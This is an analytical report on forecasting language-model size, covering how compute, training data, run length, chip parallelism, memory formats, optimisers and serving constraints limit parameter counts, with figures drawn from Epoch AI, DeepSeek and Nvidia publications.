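6 × N × D + 2 × N × D_served = total compute

D_served is the number of tokens the model will process for users over its lifetime. Once it reaches three times the number of training tokens, serving has used as much computation as training. Training on more text adds computation only once, while adding parameters increases the computation for every token served, so heavy use favours a smaller model trained on more text.

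Meta trained Llama 3 70B on 15 trillion tokens. At 40 tokens per parameter, the same compute would have trained a model of about 160 billion parameters, which would cost 2.3 times as much to run. Meta kept its largest model, with 405 billion parameters, close to the compute-optimal ratio, but trained the smaller ones on far more text per parameter.

This practice has spread. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the ratio of training data to active parameters, r, has grown 3.1-fold a year in openly released language models since 2022. If compute grows fivefold a year while r grows 3.1-fold, active parameters grow by a factor of √(5 ÷ 3.1) a year, or about 27 per cent. If r stayed constant, they would more than double each year. The two trends cover different sets of models, so this calculation is rough, but it fits the slow growth in active parameters among recent open models.

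Developers also spend a rising share of compute on post-training, the reinforcement learning and other tuning that follows the main training run. This improves a model without making it larger. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI believes this was because post-training offered better returns at the time and OpenAI could not yet scale it enough to use as much compute as GPT-4.5.

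### What better hardware adds by itself

If a developer has the same budget every year, trains for the same length of time, and keeps r and utilisation constant, training compute grows only as fast as price-performance. The long-run estimates in the previous section were 30 per cent a year for leading chips and roughly 37 per cent for Nvidia's best GPUs. Active parameters grow with the square root of compute, so they increase by 14 to 17 per cent a year and double every 4.4 to 5.3 years.

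A developer who can afford to train 100 billion active parameters today could therefore afford 190 to 220 billion in five years. Epoch AI's figure for price-performance growth among chips sold since 2023 is higher, at 49 per cent a year. At that rate, the number of parameters would grow by 22 per cent a year and double in three and a half years, but the figure comes largely from one change of chip generation.

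These rates are low enough that a change in training practice can cancel them. If r rises by more than 30 to 37 per cent a year, a fixed budget buys a smaller model each year, even as chips improve.

### Where the rest of the growth comes from

Training compute for frontier models has grown much faster than this, at fivefold a year, as noted earlier. An Epoch AI summary from mid-2026 gives a 90 per cent confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold, which includes the four- to fivefold growth Epoch AI reported when it launched its hardware database.

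Growth factors multiply, so working out each one's share requires logarithms. If price-performance grows 30 per cent a year and training computation grows fivefold, price-performance accounts for about a sixth of the growth (ln 1.3 / ln 5 = 0.26 / 1.61). Its share is about a fifth if it grows 37 per cent a year, and about a quarter if it grows 49 per cent. The rest has to come from spending. Epoch AI's separate estimate that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year fits this well, since 3.5 × 1.3 is 4.6 and 3.5 × 1.49 is 5.2.

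For frontier models since 2018, Epoch AI estimates that chip speed rose 1.41-fold a year, the number of chips 1.69-fold and the length of training runs 1.53-fold. On a log scale, these account for about 27, 41 and 33 per cent of the growth in training compute. Chip speed's share is larger than that of price-performance above because faster chips have also cost more, so part of the gain in speed came from extra spending. Utilisation seems to have improved by about 10 per cent a year, but that estimate rests on only 22 models, and its lower end is no improvement.

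Fivefold annual growth is an average since 2020, and it is hard to tell whether it has continued. In mid-2026, the largest run known to Epoch AI was still xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At fivefold growth, a run a year later would have used 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Leading developers publish little about their training, so there may well have been larger runs that outsiders could not estimate. The trend is well supported up to 2025 and plausible since then.

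The supply of chips also limits the growth of training compute. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of all AI chips sold in a quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The top laboratories can increase their compute faster than that only by taking a larger share of the total. They can still do so because others hold most of the world's AI compute, but Epoch AI expects that the top laboratories may hold a much larger share within a few years. Their growth would then depend on the growth of chip production, in an industry where capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

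The second is the length of runs. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* attributes about a third of the growth since 2020 to longer training. Had every frontier run lasted one year, compute would have grown 3.2-fold a year instead of 4.8-fold. The square-root rule turns each of these cases into a rate for active parameters:

| Case | Compute growth a year | Active parameter growth a year | Doubling time of parameters |
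|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget, price-performance up 30% | 1.3× | 14% | 5.3 years |
| Fixed budget, price-performance up 37% | 1.37× | 17% | 4.4 years |
| Compute grows only as fast as chip sales | 2.5× | 58% | 1.5 years |
| Run length stops growing | 3.2× | 79% | 1.2 years |
| Trend since 2020 continues | 5× | 124% | 10 months |

### How long a run can last

Nothing technical stops a developer from training for several years. What makes it unattractive is that a competitor who starts later will have better chips. Epoch AI turned this into a limit in *The Longest Training Run* (2022). Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and must finish by time T. Chips improve at a steady rate g, so a dollar spent at time S buys speed in proportion to e^(gS), and the run lasts T − S. The total computation per dollar is therefore proportional to

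(T − S) × e^(gS)

Delaying the start of a training run by a day allows it to use slightly faster hardware but loses a day of training. The gain and the loss balance when the length of the run, T − S, equals 1/g, where g is the growth rate of hardware price-performance. At the time, g was about 0.28 a year, so the longest sensible run was 3.55 years.

That basic version counts only better chips. Waiting also brings better algorithms and, for most laboratories, a larger budget, both of which strengthen the case for starting late. Adding algorithmic progress to better chips cut the limit to 1.22 years. Adding rising budgets instead cut it to 9 months, and combining all three cut it to 2.5 months.

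Epoch AI later updated its limit on the length of training runs for the case that counts only improvements in chips and algorithms. It left out budget growth because a developer whose budget is growing can add new chips during a run. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year and chip price-performance grows 1.35-fold, the limit is 1 ÷ (ln 3 + ln 1.35) = 0.715 years, or 8.6 months, with a confidence interval of 6 to 14 months. Frontier runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year. At that rate they would reach the limit around May 2027, though any date from 2025 to 2029 is possible.

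In 2023, a group of Harvard students tested the original argument on 95 past training runs and found that it described developers' behavior poorly. Developers who were waiting for better hardware should have used new chips, but the average run used a GPU that was two and a half years out of date and provided about half the computation per dollar then available. If developers were trading longer runs against better hardware, longer runs should have used worse hardware than shorter ones from the same year, but they did not. Researchers associated with EleutherAI told the students that hardware and software progress is too hard to predict for anyone to plan a run around it.

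The group also found two weak assumptions in the reasoning for the limits. Chips improve in jumps a year or more apart, so delaying a run by a few weeks usually gains nothing, and a developer can keep using its chips or rent them out after the run ends. The limits held up better than the reasoning. The longest run in the data lasted six months, which ruled out only the strictest version, then set at 5.4 months. The students' own rough estimate for runs before 2030 was also about six months.

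Developers may stop a training run at six or twelve months for this reason or to release a product, but the difference matters little for a forecast, because longer runs can supply only a few more years of growth in either case.

### When the text runs out

The square-root rule assumes that a developer with more compute can always find more text. Our World in Data reports that the datasets for large language models have tripled in size every year since 2010. Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that people have written roughly 300 trillion tokens of usable public text. A dataset of 15 trillion tokens that tripled each year would exceed that total in under three years.

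How soon the shortage matters depends on r. At Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens would be enough to train a dense model with 15 trillion parameters, which would take 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. At DeepSeek-V3's 400 tokens per active parameter, the same text would be enough for a model with only 750 billion active parameters. Training it would take 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, less than three times what xAI used for Grok 4.

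Developers who run short of new text can train on the same text several times. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, found that up to four passes over a dataset were almost as good as new text, and that further passes helped less and less until they added nothing. Four passes would quadruple the usable tokens. With r unchanged, the parameters would also quadruple and the compute would rise 16-fold, from 1.4 × 10²⁷ to about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Developers can also have a model rewrite the text. Moonshot's team reports for Kimi K2 that training on rewritten text taught facts better than repeating the original passages did.

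The other response to a data shortage is to use the extra compute to train a larger model on the same amount of text. If the amount of data D is fixed, the number of parameters N = C ÷ 6D rises in direct proportion to compute C, so 100 times the compute allows 100 times the parameters. A forecast that assumes a data shortage could therefore project larger models than one that assumes plentiful data.

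The evidence that such models would be worth training is thinner. Muennighoff and colleagues found that, when text is limited, the number of passes over it should grow faster than the number of parameters as compute increases. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, had more success with larger models. Under ordinary training, their larger models eventually memorised the text and did worse on new text. With about 30 times the usual weight decay, a penalty on large parameter values, the models kept improving as they grew. But the study used only 200 million tokens, far fewer than a frontier dataset contains. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* also reports that reasoning got worse when models had too many parameters for their text, even as recall of facts improved.

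Taken together, these results favour repeating and rewriting text first. A forecaster who counts on proportional growth in parameters is relying on small experiments.

### When more chips stop helping

Buying more chips has been the largest source of growth in compute, but it works only if the chips can share one training run efficiently. Developers can give different chips different parts of the batch (data parallelism), different layers (pipeline parallelism), different slices of the same matrix (tensor parallelism) or different experts (expert parallelism). All four methods require the chips to exchange results, and large runs combine several of them. Falcon-180B's developers split the batch 64 ways, the layers 8 ways and the matrices 8 ways, using 4,096 GPUs in total.

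Splitting a matrix multiplication into smaller pieces makes it less efficient, because the arithmetic shrinks faster than the data movement. Multiplying two square matrices with d rows takes about 2d³ operations but moves only about 3d² numbers to and from memory. Halving d therefore cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the data movement only to a quarter. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculate that an H100 working in 8-bit format needs matrices of about 900 rows to keep its processor fully used. With much smaller matrices, the processor is idle while it waits for data. Chips also wait for data from each other, because the amount each one has to exchange grows as developers divide the work further.

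Larger models need more text and so more training steps. To fit those steps into the same few months, developers have to split each step across more chips, which leaves each chip with a smaller piece. Larger models also have larger matrices to split, but this only partly offsets the shrinkage. Developers could avoid it by processing more tokens per step, but only up to the critical batch size, beyond which the gradient is already accurate and extra tokens add little.

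Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* puts the threshold at 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for a three-month run using 2024 hardware and methods. A compute-optimal dense model trained with that much computation would have around 15 trillion parameters. The underlying paper rounds the threshold to 10²⁸ FLOP and adds that the best high-bandwidth inter-server links then on sale could raise it to about 10³⁰.

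Past the threshold, training is still possible but wasteful. In a typical case, utilisation falls with the cube root of the number of chips, so eight times as many chips do four times the work. If compute grows fivefold a year from Grok 4, the largest runs would reach 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in late 2027. Data centre capacity may be slightly behind that. The largest data centre in Epoch AI's records has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, which could do about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months at 40 per cent utilisation in 16-bit format. A Meta site in the same records should reach the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, enough for about 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP on the same assumptions.

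There is also a limit that no number of chips can get past. The steps of a training run have to happen one after another, and so do the layers within each step. With 20 tokens per parameter and a batch of B tokens, a run has 20N ÷ B steps. Epoch AI assumes two matrix multiplications per layer on the way forward and two on the way back, each followed by a message between chips that takes at least a time t_latency. The run fits into its allotted time t_train only if

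N ≤ (t_train × B) ÷ (80 × layers × t_latency)

For a three-month training run with a batch of 4 million tokens, 120 layers and a latency of 9 microseconds, the limit is about 400 trillion parameters, or 2 × 10³¹ FLOP of training compute. Each training step would then last about 4 milliseconds, all of it spent waiting for messages.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that faster links would bring only a limited gain, allowing runs at most 100 times larger. Memory bandwidth, network bandwidth and latency would have to improve together, and latency has improved the least since 2017 of all the hardware measures Epoch AI compared. The largest run the H100 could sustain efficiently was smaller than the older A100's, because the H100's arithmetic had sped up more than its memory and links.

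Changes in training method could raise the limits much further. In both formulas, the largest possible run grows with the square of the batch size. The main estimate assumes that the critical batch size grows with the sixth root of compute, or 4.6-fold for every 10,000-fold increase. Tian and colleagues found that the *best* batch size for mixtures of experts grew with the 0.36 power, or 29-fold over the same range. The best batch size is a different quantity from the critical one, and they measured it on small models, but their result suggests that batch size could grow faster than the main estimate assumes. A rule from Zhang and colleagues (2024), which ties batch size to the amount of training text, gives roughly ninefold growth over that range for a compute-optimal dense model. Even that is enough to raise Epoch AI's efficient limit from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Wider models with fewer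 layers would also raise the limits, though hardly anyone has published tests of how much quality they lose.

Both limits also grow with the square of the run's length, and the published thresholds assume a run of only three months. A nine-month run, about as long as the waiting argument allows, would raise both limits ninefold. Efficiency would then not drop until nearly 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, even with the cautious batch-size rule. If training compute grows fivefold a year from Grok 4, the largest runs would reach that size in early 2029.

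## From more memory to more parameters

Dividing a system's memory by 16 bytes gives the number of parameters it can hold during training. An 80 GB accelerator such as Nvidia's H100 holds about 5 billion. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) reports that Nvidia's Rubin GPU, the successor to Blackwell, has 288 GB of memory and that the standard Rubin rack has 72 GPUs. One GPU would hold 18 billion parameters, and the rack, with 20.7 TB, would hold 1.3 trillion. A cluster of 100,000 Rubin GPUs would hold 1,800 trillion, over 600 times as many as Kimi K3 has.

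Actual capacity is lower, because activations and temporary data also take up memory. The 16-byte rule implies that a 32 GB GPU can hold 2 billion parameters, but Rajbhandari and colleagues could fit only 1.3 billion. When they split the optimiser's data over 64 GPUs, they fit 6.2 billion of a theoretical 7.6 billion. Some of the loss came from fragmentation, which leaves free memory in pieces too small to use. In extreme cases, training ran out of memory with over 30 per cent still free. If 65 to 80 per cent of theoretical capacity is still usable today, an 80 GB chip can train 3 to 4 billion parameters, a Rubin GPU 12 to 15 billion and a Rubin rack roughly a trillion.

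### Splitting the model's data

In ordinary data parallelism, every GPU stores a full copy of the model and processes its own part of the batch, so adding GPUs speeds up training but doesn't make room for a larger model. In 2019, the limit with 32 GB GPUs was about 1.4 billion parameters, no matter how many GPUs a developer had.

ZeRO, a method Rajbhandari and colleagues published that year, removes the duplicate copies in three stages. It splits the optimiser's data among the GPUs, then the gradients, and finally the weights. The table shows the effect for a model with 7.5 billion parameters trained on 64 GPUs.

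| What n GPUs split | Bytes per parameter on each GPU | Memory per GPU in the example | Numbers exchanged per parameter per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 120 GB | 2 |
| Optimiser data | 4 + 12/n | 31.4 GB | 2 |
| Optimiser data and gradients | 2 + 14/n | 16.6 GB | 2 |
| Optimiser data, gradients and weights | 16/n | 1.9 GB | 3 |

The first two stages of ZeRO add no communication. In ordinary data parallelism, the GPUs make two exchanges per step, each about the size of the model. Each GPU collects the summed gradients for its own share of the parameters, then receives the sums for all the other shares. With ZeRO, each GPU uses its sums to update its own share of the weights and sends out the new weights instead of the sums. Also splitting the weights requires a third exchange, because every GPU must fetch each layer's weights for the forward pass and again for the backward pass.

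For a dense model with 100 billion parameters in 16-bit format, three exchanges total 600 GB per GPU per step, and adding GPUs does not reduce this. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a speed of 50 GB a second for connections between servers. At that speed, the exchanges take 12 seconds, in which a GPU that achieves 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s could process 8,000 tokens. With a batch of 4 million tokens, this method alone could therefore keep only about 500 GPUs busy. It removes the memory limit, but large runs need other kinds of splitting too.

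### Splitting layers, matrices and experts

Pipeline parallelism, which gives each GPU a group of layers, needs much less communication because GPUs exchange data only where one group ends and the next begins. Its main drawback is idle time, since the last GPU has nothing to do until the first results reach it, and the first GPUs finish early or wait for gradients to come back. Developers reduce the idle time by splitting the batch into small pieces and sending them through one after another. In the standard schedule, the idle time equals the time for one piece multiplied by one less than the number of stages. With 16 stages and 64 pieces, it adds 15/64, or 23 per cent, to the length of each step. DeepSeek more than halved the idle time for DeepSeek-V3 by feeding pieces in from both ends, but each GPU then had to store two copies of its weights.

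Tensor parallelism splits individual matrices across GPUs, which have to exchange results at every layer, so it works well only over very fast links. When Rajbhandari and colleagues split a 40-billion-parameter model across two servers this way, each GPU achieved about 5 trillion FLOP/s, less than 5 per cent of its peak. *Cerebras Sets Record for Largest AI Models Ever Trained on Single Device* (Hestness, Vecharynski and colleagues, 2022) notes that developers usually limited this kind of splitting to the four or eight GPUs in a server. Rubin's rack, with 72 closely linked GPUs, allows much wider splits.

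Expert parallelism places different experts on different GPUs and sends each token to the experts the router picks. In DeepSeek-V3's training, these transfers took about as long as the arithmetic. DeepSeek avoided most of the delay by running the transfers and arithmetic at the same time, but had to reserve 20 of the 132 processing units on each GPU for communication.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives a rule for the bandwidth such a model needs to hide the transfers completely. The larger version, V4 Pro, needs 1 GB a second for every 6.1 trillion FLOP/s. A Blackwell GPU with a peak of 5,000 trillion FLOP/s in FP8 would need about 800 GB a second, eight times what an 800-gigabit network card carries. This favours keeping a layer's experts within one scale-up system.

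### Recomputing and offloading

Recalculating activations during the backward pass saves memory but increases the arithmetic by up to about a third, because it repeats the forward pass. DeepSeek keeps the extra arithmetic much lower by recalculating only the operations that take little computation and storing many of the other activations in FP8. GPUs that split a matrix can also split the saved activations. Rajbhandari and colleagues calculated that, for a model with 100 billion parameters on 16 GPUs, this would cut the saved activations from 33 GB per GPU to 2 GB while adding less than 10 per cent to the communication between those GPUs.

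Offloading moves data to the ordinary memory attached to a server's CPUs, which is larger but slower to reach. A Rubin rack has 36 CPUs with up to 1.5 TB of this memory each, or about 55 TB in total. If the optimiser's 12 bytes per parameter go there and the other 4 stay on the GPUs, the rack can hold about 4.6 trillion parameters instead of 1.3 trillion.

The time offloading adds depends on the batch size. In each step, the GPUs send 2 bytes of gradient per parameter to the CPUs and get 2 bytes of updated weights back. For 4.6 trillion parameters, that is about 510 GB per CPU, which takes 0.3 seconds over Rubin's link of 1.8 TB a second. DeepSeek-V4 Pro's batches reached 94 million tokens, and a Rubin rack would need about four minutes to do the arithmetic for a batch that size, so the transfer would add very little. It adds much more when batches are small or links are slow. Rajbhandari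 and colleagues cite earlier systems that spent up to half their training time moving data between GPU and CPU. Offloading has also become more expensive because the price of ordinary memory has risen sharply, as Chu and colleagues report.

Disks hold even more but are far slower. At roughly 10 GB a second, reading and rewriting the optimiser's data for a model with 10 billion parameters would add 24 seconds to each training step.

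Cerebras, which makes chips the size of a whole silicon wafer, went furthest in separating memory from arithmetic. In 2022, Hestness and colleagues trained models with up to 20 billion parameters on a single machine by storing the weights in a separate unit and streaming them to the chip one layer at a time. The company said the design could handle a model of any size, which is true of memory, but one machine would still need a very long time to train a very large model.

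### When memory is the limit

When a model is split across enough chips, their memory works almost as one pool, and processing power usually becomes the limit before memory does. Meta's first Llama model, with 65 billion parameters, needed about 1 TB for weights, gradients and optimiser data, according to Farhadi and Pratt. Thirteen A100s have that much memory, but the training run took 1.02 million chip-hours, so finishing in two months required about 700 of them. DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters took up about 5 per cent of the memory of the 2,048 GPUs that trained it, not counting duplicate copies.

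The gap widens as clusters grow. Ten times as many chips have ten times the memory, but by the square-root rule they can do only enough arithmetic to train about three times as many parameters. The table compares the two limits for Rubin GPUs, assuming a three-month run at 40 per cent utilisation and 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per GPU in 16-bit format. The dense model trains on 20 tokens per parameter. The mixture of experts has 30 times as many total parameters as active ones and trains on 400 tokens per active parameter, much like recent Chinese open models.

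| Rubin GPUs | Parameters that fit | Parameters the arithmetic can train, dense | Parameters the arithmetic can train, mixture of experts (total) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 billion | 10 billion | 68 billion |
| 8 (one server) | 144 billion | 29 billion | 193 billion |
| 72 (one rack) | 1.3 trillion | 86 billion | 580 billion |
| 100,000 | 1,800 trillion | 3.2 trillion | 22 trillion |

For the mixture of experts, memory is the tighter limit up to about 14 GPUs, and arithmetic is the tighter limit above that. For the dense model, arithmetic is the tighter limit even on one GPU. FP8 is over four times as fast on Rubin, so using it could double the figures in the last two columns and raise the crossover for mixtures of experts to about 60 GPUs. Memory also limits small buyers more than the table suggests, because many of them adapt an existing model with relatively little text. This takes little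 arithmetic, but if they adjust all the weights, it takes nearly as much memory per parameter as training a new model.

Memory still affects large clusters indirectly. When each chip has less memory, developers have to split the model into smaller pieces, and each split adds communication between chips. DeepSeek reduced V3's memory use enough to train it without splitting matrices across chips.

### Training in FP8 and FP4

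Most of the benefit of shorter number formats so far has been speed, rather than fitting more parameters into the same memory. Developers use them for the matrix multiplications but keep a more precise master copy of each weight for the updates, because a single step changes most weights only slightly and a short format would lose the change. BF16, for example, always rounds away a change of less than about 0.2 per cent unless the software takes special measures.

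DeepSeek-V3 was one of the first very large models trained mostly in FP8. It has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek compared FP8 with BF16 only on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) gives their sizes as 16 billion and 230 billion parameters. With FP8, their loss, the measure of prediction error that training reduces, stayed within 0.25 per cent of the BF16 result.

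*To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) takes the custom software that DeepSeek had to write as a sign that earlier FP8 methods were not stable enough to save money, and calls for rigorous checks that any new method matches BF16. DeepSeek's tests partly meet that demand, but they cover only its own designs and training runs much shorter than the final one.

FP4 is harder, because each number can take only 15 values: zero and plus or minus 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Nvidia's version, NVFP4, gives every block of 16 numbers a shared 8-bit scale factor, for an average of 4.5 bits per number. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), Nvidia trained a model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens this way and compared it with an FP8 version. The FP4 model's loss was less than 1 per cent higher for most of the run and slightly over 1.5 per cent higher at the end. The two models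 scored almost the same on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning (62.58 and 62.62 per cent), but the FP4 model did worse on coding (56.7 against 59.5 per cent). Nvidia kept about 16 per cent of the main layers in BF16, because training failed when all of them used FP4.

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes how Nvidia then used the method to train a much larger model, with 550 billion total and 55 billion active parameters, on 20 trillion tokens. To check the quality, Nvidia switched copies of the model to BF16 after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens and trained each for another 74 billion tokens. The first two copies ended with a loss about a third of a per cent lower than the FP4 model's. The gap nearly vanished in the third comparison, but that result is weak evidence because training had become unstable in both formats by then.

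These are small losses for a large gain in speed. But the copies had done most of their training in FP4, so the test cannot show how well a model trained in BF16 from the start would have performed. By the 6ND formula, the run took 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 1/75 of the estimate for Grok 4. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026), which compares FP4 methods on medium-sized models, also leaves open whether its findings hold for larger production runs.

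Training in FP8 or FP4 does little to reduce memory per parameter. Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter run kept the master weights, gradients and optimiser data in FP32. With the FP4 copy of the weights, the total was 16.5 bytes per parameter, slightly more than the standard 16. DeepSeek-V3 reduced this to about 13 bytes by storing Adam's two running averages in BF16. Shorter formats do reduce the memory needed for activations, which helps with large batches.

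### Optimisers that store less

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) points out that Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter, while Muon, a newer optimiser, keeps only one. With the other formats unchanged, this cuts the total from 16 bytes per parameter to 12. DeepSeek used Muon for most of V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, and kept Adam for a few parts such as the embedding table, which turns tokens into numbers. Model quality did not suffer, since DeepSeek chose Muon for its faster and more stable learning.

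Muon is awkward to combine with ZeRO because it needs the whole gradient of a matrix to calculate an update, while ZeRO normally splits matrices wherever is convenient. DeepSeek instead assigned whole matrices to each GPU and padded the shares to equal size, which typically increased their memory use by less than 10 per cent.

V4 Pro needs 25.6 TB of memory at 16 bytes per parameter, which is more than a Rubin rack has. At 12 bytes it needs 19.2 TB, which fits but leaves little room for activations. The obstacle would then be time, because one rack at 40 per cent utilisation would need more than two and a half years to repeat the training in 16-bit format, or about seven months in FP8.

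Researchers have cut the optimiser's data further in smaller experiments. *MuonQ* (2026) describes a way to store Muon's running average in 4 bits, which cut the optimiser's memory by a factor of up to 7.3 and matched full-precision Muon on benchmarks. In *Full-Stack FP4* (2026), Ding, Ma and colleagues stored both of Adam's averages in about 4 to 5 bits each and the master weights in BF16. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 64 billion tokens, and its loss was 0.84 per cent higher than that of a BF16 version.

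The table adds up the bytes for each method, assuming 2-byte gradients for Ding and colleagues and standard formats for whatever the two Muon methods leave unchanged.

| Method | Working weights | Gradients | Master weights | Running averages | Total bytes | Published training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's FP4 method with Adam | 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16.5 | 12 billion parameters, 10 trillion tokens |
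| Standard 16-bit with Adam | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | Long-standing convention |
| DeepSeek-V3's FP8 method | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 13 | 671 billion parameters, 14.8 trillion tokens |
| Muon | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 1.6 trillion parameters, 33 trillion tokens |
| Muon with 4-bit average | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 8.5 | Experiments below production scale |
| Ding and colleagues | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1.2 | 5.7 | 3 billion parameters, 64 billion tokens |

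At 5.7 bytes per parameter, an 80 GB chip would hold 14 billion parameters and a Rubin GPU about 50 billion. The practical gain is smaller. When Ding and colleagues ran four layers of a model on an RTX 5090 consumer card, peak memory with Adam fell by 38 to 42 per cent, enough to fit a model about 1.7 times as large. They measured loss on older GPUs that simulated FP4 arithmetic, so no single run shows both the model's quality and the memory saving.

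If developers could store the weights, the gradients and one running average in 4 bits each, the total would be 1.5 bytes per parameter, about a tenth of the conventional 16. None of these runs comes close to that, and the master weights are the hardest part to shrink. A forecaster can reasonably count on a one-time fall from 16 bytes to 12, and perhaps to 8. Even the fall to 5.7 bytes would help only as much as four years of growth in the best GPU's memory, at 30 per cent a year.

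### What a fixed budget buys

The amount of memory a fixed budget can buy grows much more slowly, because the prices of the best GPUs have risen almost as fast as their memory. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory per dollar grew by 5.8 per cent a year. At that rate, the largest model that fits would grow by about three quarters in a decade and double in about 12 years.

Arithmetic per dollar grows about 24-fold over the same decade, which allows 4.9 times the parameters by the square-root rule. Memory therefore becomes the tighter limit sooner or later, but how soon depends on the kind of model. Consider a buyer who can afford eight Rubin GPUs today and the equivalent in later years:

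| Limit | Today | In ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Memory, at 16 bytes per parameter | 144 billion | 250 billion |
| Arithmetic, dense model | 29 billion | 140 billion |
| Arithmetic, mixture of experts (total) | 193 billion | 950 billion |

For a mixture of experts, memory is already the tighter limit, and in ten years the available compute could train a model almost four times larger than would fit in memory. For a dense model, compute would remain the tighter limit for about 15 years. At the 9 per cent rate that Del Sozzo and colleagues found for all data-centre GPUs, these gaps would change more slowly. The buyer can also ease the memory limit by offloading, switching to Muon or choosing a lower total-to-active ratio. Going from 16 bytes per parameter to 8 would increase the model size that fits in memory by as much as 12 years of falling memory prices would.

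### The serving limit

Serving a model to users has its own memory limits. Capacity limits the model's total parameters:

bytes per parameter × total parameters + stored context for all users ≤ memory capacity

Bandwidth limits its active parameters. When a system generates text for one user, the speed can be at most

tokens per second ≤ bandwidth ÷ (bytes per parameter × active parameters + stored context)

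If users accept half the speed, the same hardware can serve a model with about twice the active parameters. This limit applies to generating text. The speed of reading a prompt depends mainly on how fast the chip does arithmetic, as Chu and colleagues note, because the chip can process many of the prompt's tokens each time it reads the weights.

Serving many users together reduces how often a model's weights must be read per token, but it takes a large system. Nine 80 GB GPUs could hold DeepSeek-V3's weights, which take up about 0.7 TB in FP8. DeepSeek used groups of at least 320 GPUs to generate text, with one expert per layer on each GPU. Each expert received tokens from many users at once, so one read of its weights served them all. Even so, memory access remained the bottleneck. A developer with few users cannot fill such a system, so it pays more per token to run a very large model.

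Number formats with fewer bits relax both limits. In Nvidia's tests of Nemotron 3.5 Super, a model with 120 billion total and 12 billion active parameters, the FP4 version generated 2.43 times as much text per second as the BF16 version. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports a top rate of 4,856 tokens a second per GPU when every user gets at least 50 tokens a second, so one GPU could serve up to 97 people at a time.

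Speculative decoding partly gets around the bandwidth limit. A small add-on predicts the next several tokens, and the full model checks them all in a single pass, so one read of the weights can produce more than one token. Nemotron 3.5 Super averaged between 4.6 and 4.7 tokens per pass on Nvidia's test. Speed rises by less than that factor, because predicting the tokens takes time and checking several at once can activate more experts.

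Developers can also shrink the stored context. DeepSeek-V4's designers cut it to about 2 per cent of what a common design would need for a million tokens. This frees memory for more parameters and reduces the data the chips must read for each token, though they still have to read the active weights on every pass.

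## Reading the chip makers' roadmaps

For the next two or three years, chip makers' announcements are a better guide to chip performance than a fitted trend. A trend gives an average rate, but chips improve in jumps, and the makers have already designed the next few. They also have to order wafers, memory and circuit boards long before the first sale. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Nvidia had $540 billion in commitments to suppliers and customers. Further out, roadmaps give little more than code names, such as Feynman for the architecture that Nvidia plans after Rubin. A long forecast therefore has to switch from announced products to fitted trends, probably around 2028.

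### From announcement to installation

An announced chip is a plan with target specifications. The maker then produces samples, early working chips that it tests and sends to large customers. Problems with heat or packaging often appear at this stage. Shipping begins when customers receive finished systems. Wide installation, which matters most for training, comes later.

Nvidia's Rubin chip took more than two years to get from the roadmap to customers. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Unveils Next-Gen Rubin, Rubin Ultra, Blackwell Ultra GPUs* reported in 2024 that Nvidia had scheduled Rubin for 2026 and an Ultra version for 2027. TweakTown's *NVIDIA confirms next-gen Rubin AI GPUs with HBM4 are in the fab* reported that the first chips were in production at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC in 2025. Nvidia announced full production in August 2026 and said in November that the Rubin rack had shipped. Rubin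 brought in $20 billion in its first quarter on sale, nearly a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue.

Nvidia kept to the year it had promised for Rubin, but more precise predictions proved wrong. Wccftech had expected mass production of the GPUs in late 2025 and of complete systems in the first half of 2026. Nvidia also changed Rubin's specifications, raising the stated memory bandwidth from 13 TB a second to 22 TB in January 2026. In October, Schilling reported in *Für Vera Rubin* that Nvidia had lowered its requirements for both memory speed and the links between GPUs. The 22 TB figure is therefore best treated as an announced target in forecasts that depend on bandwidth.

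A new chip can make up most of its maker's sales soon after it ships. Nvidia had scheduled the B300 for the second half of 2025. By January 2026, the B300 was generating most of the company's AI revenue, while the H100 brought in less than 10 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

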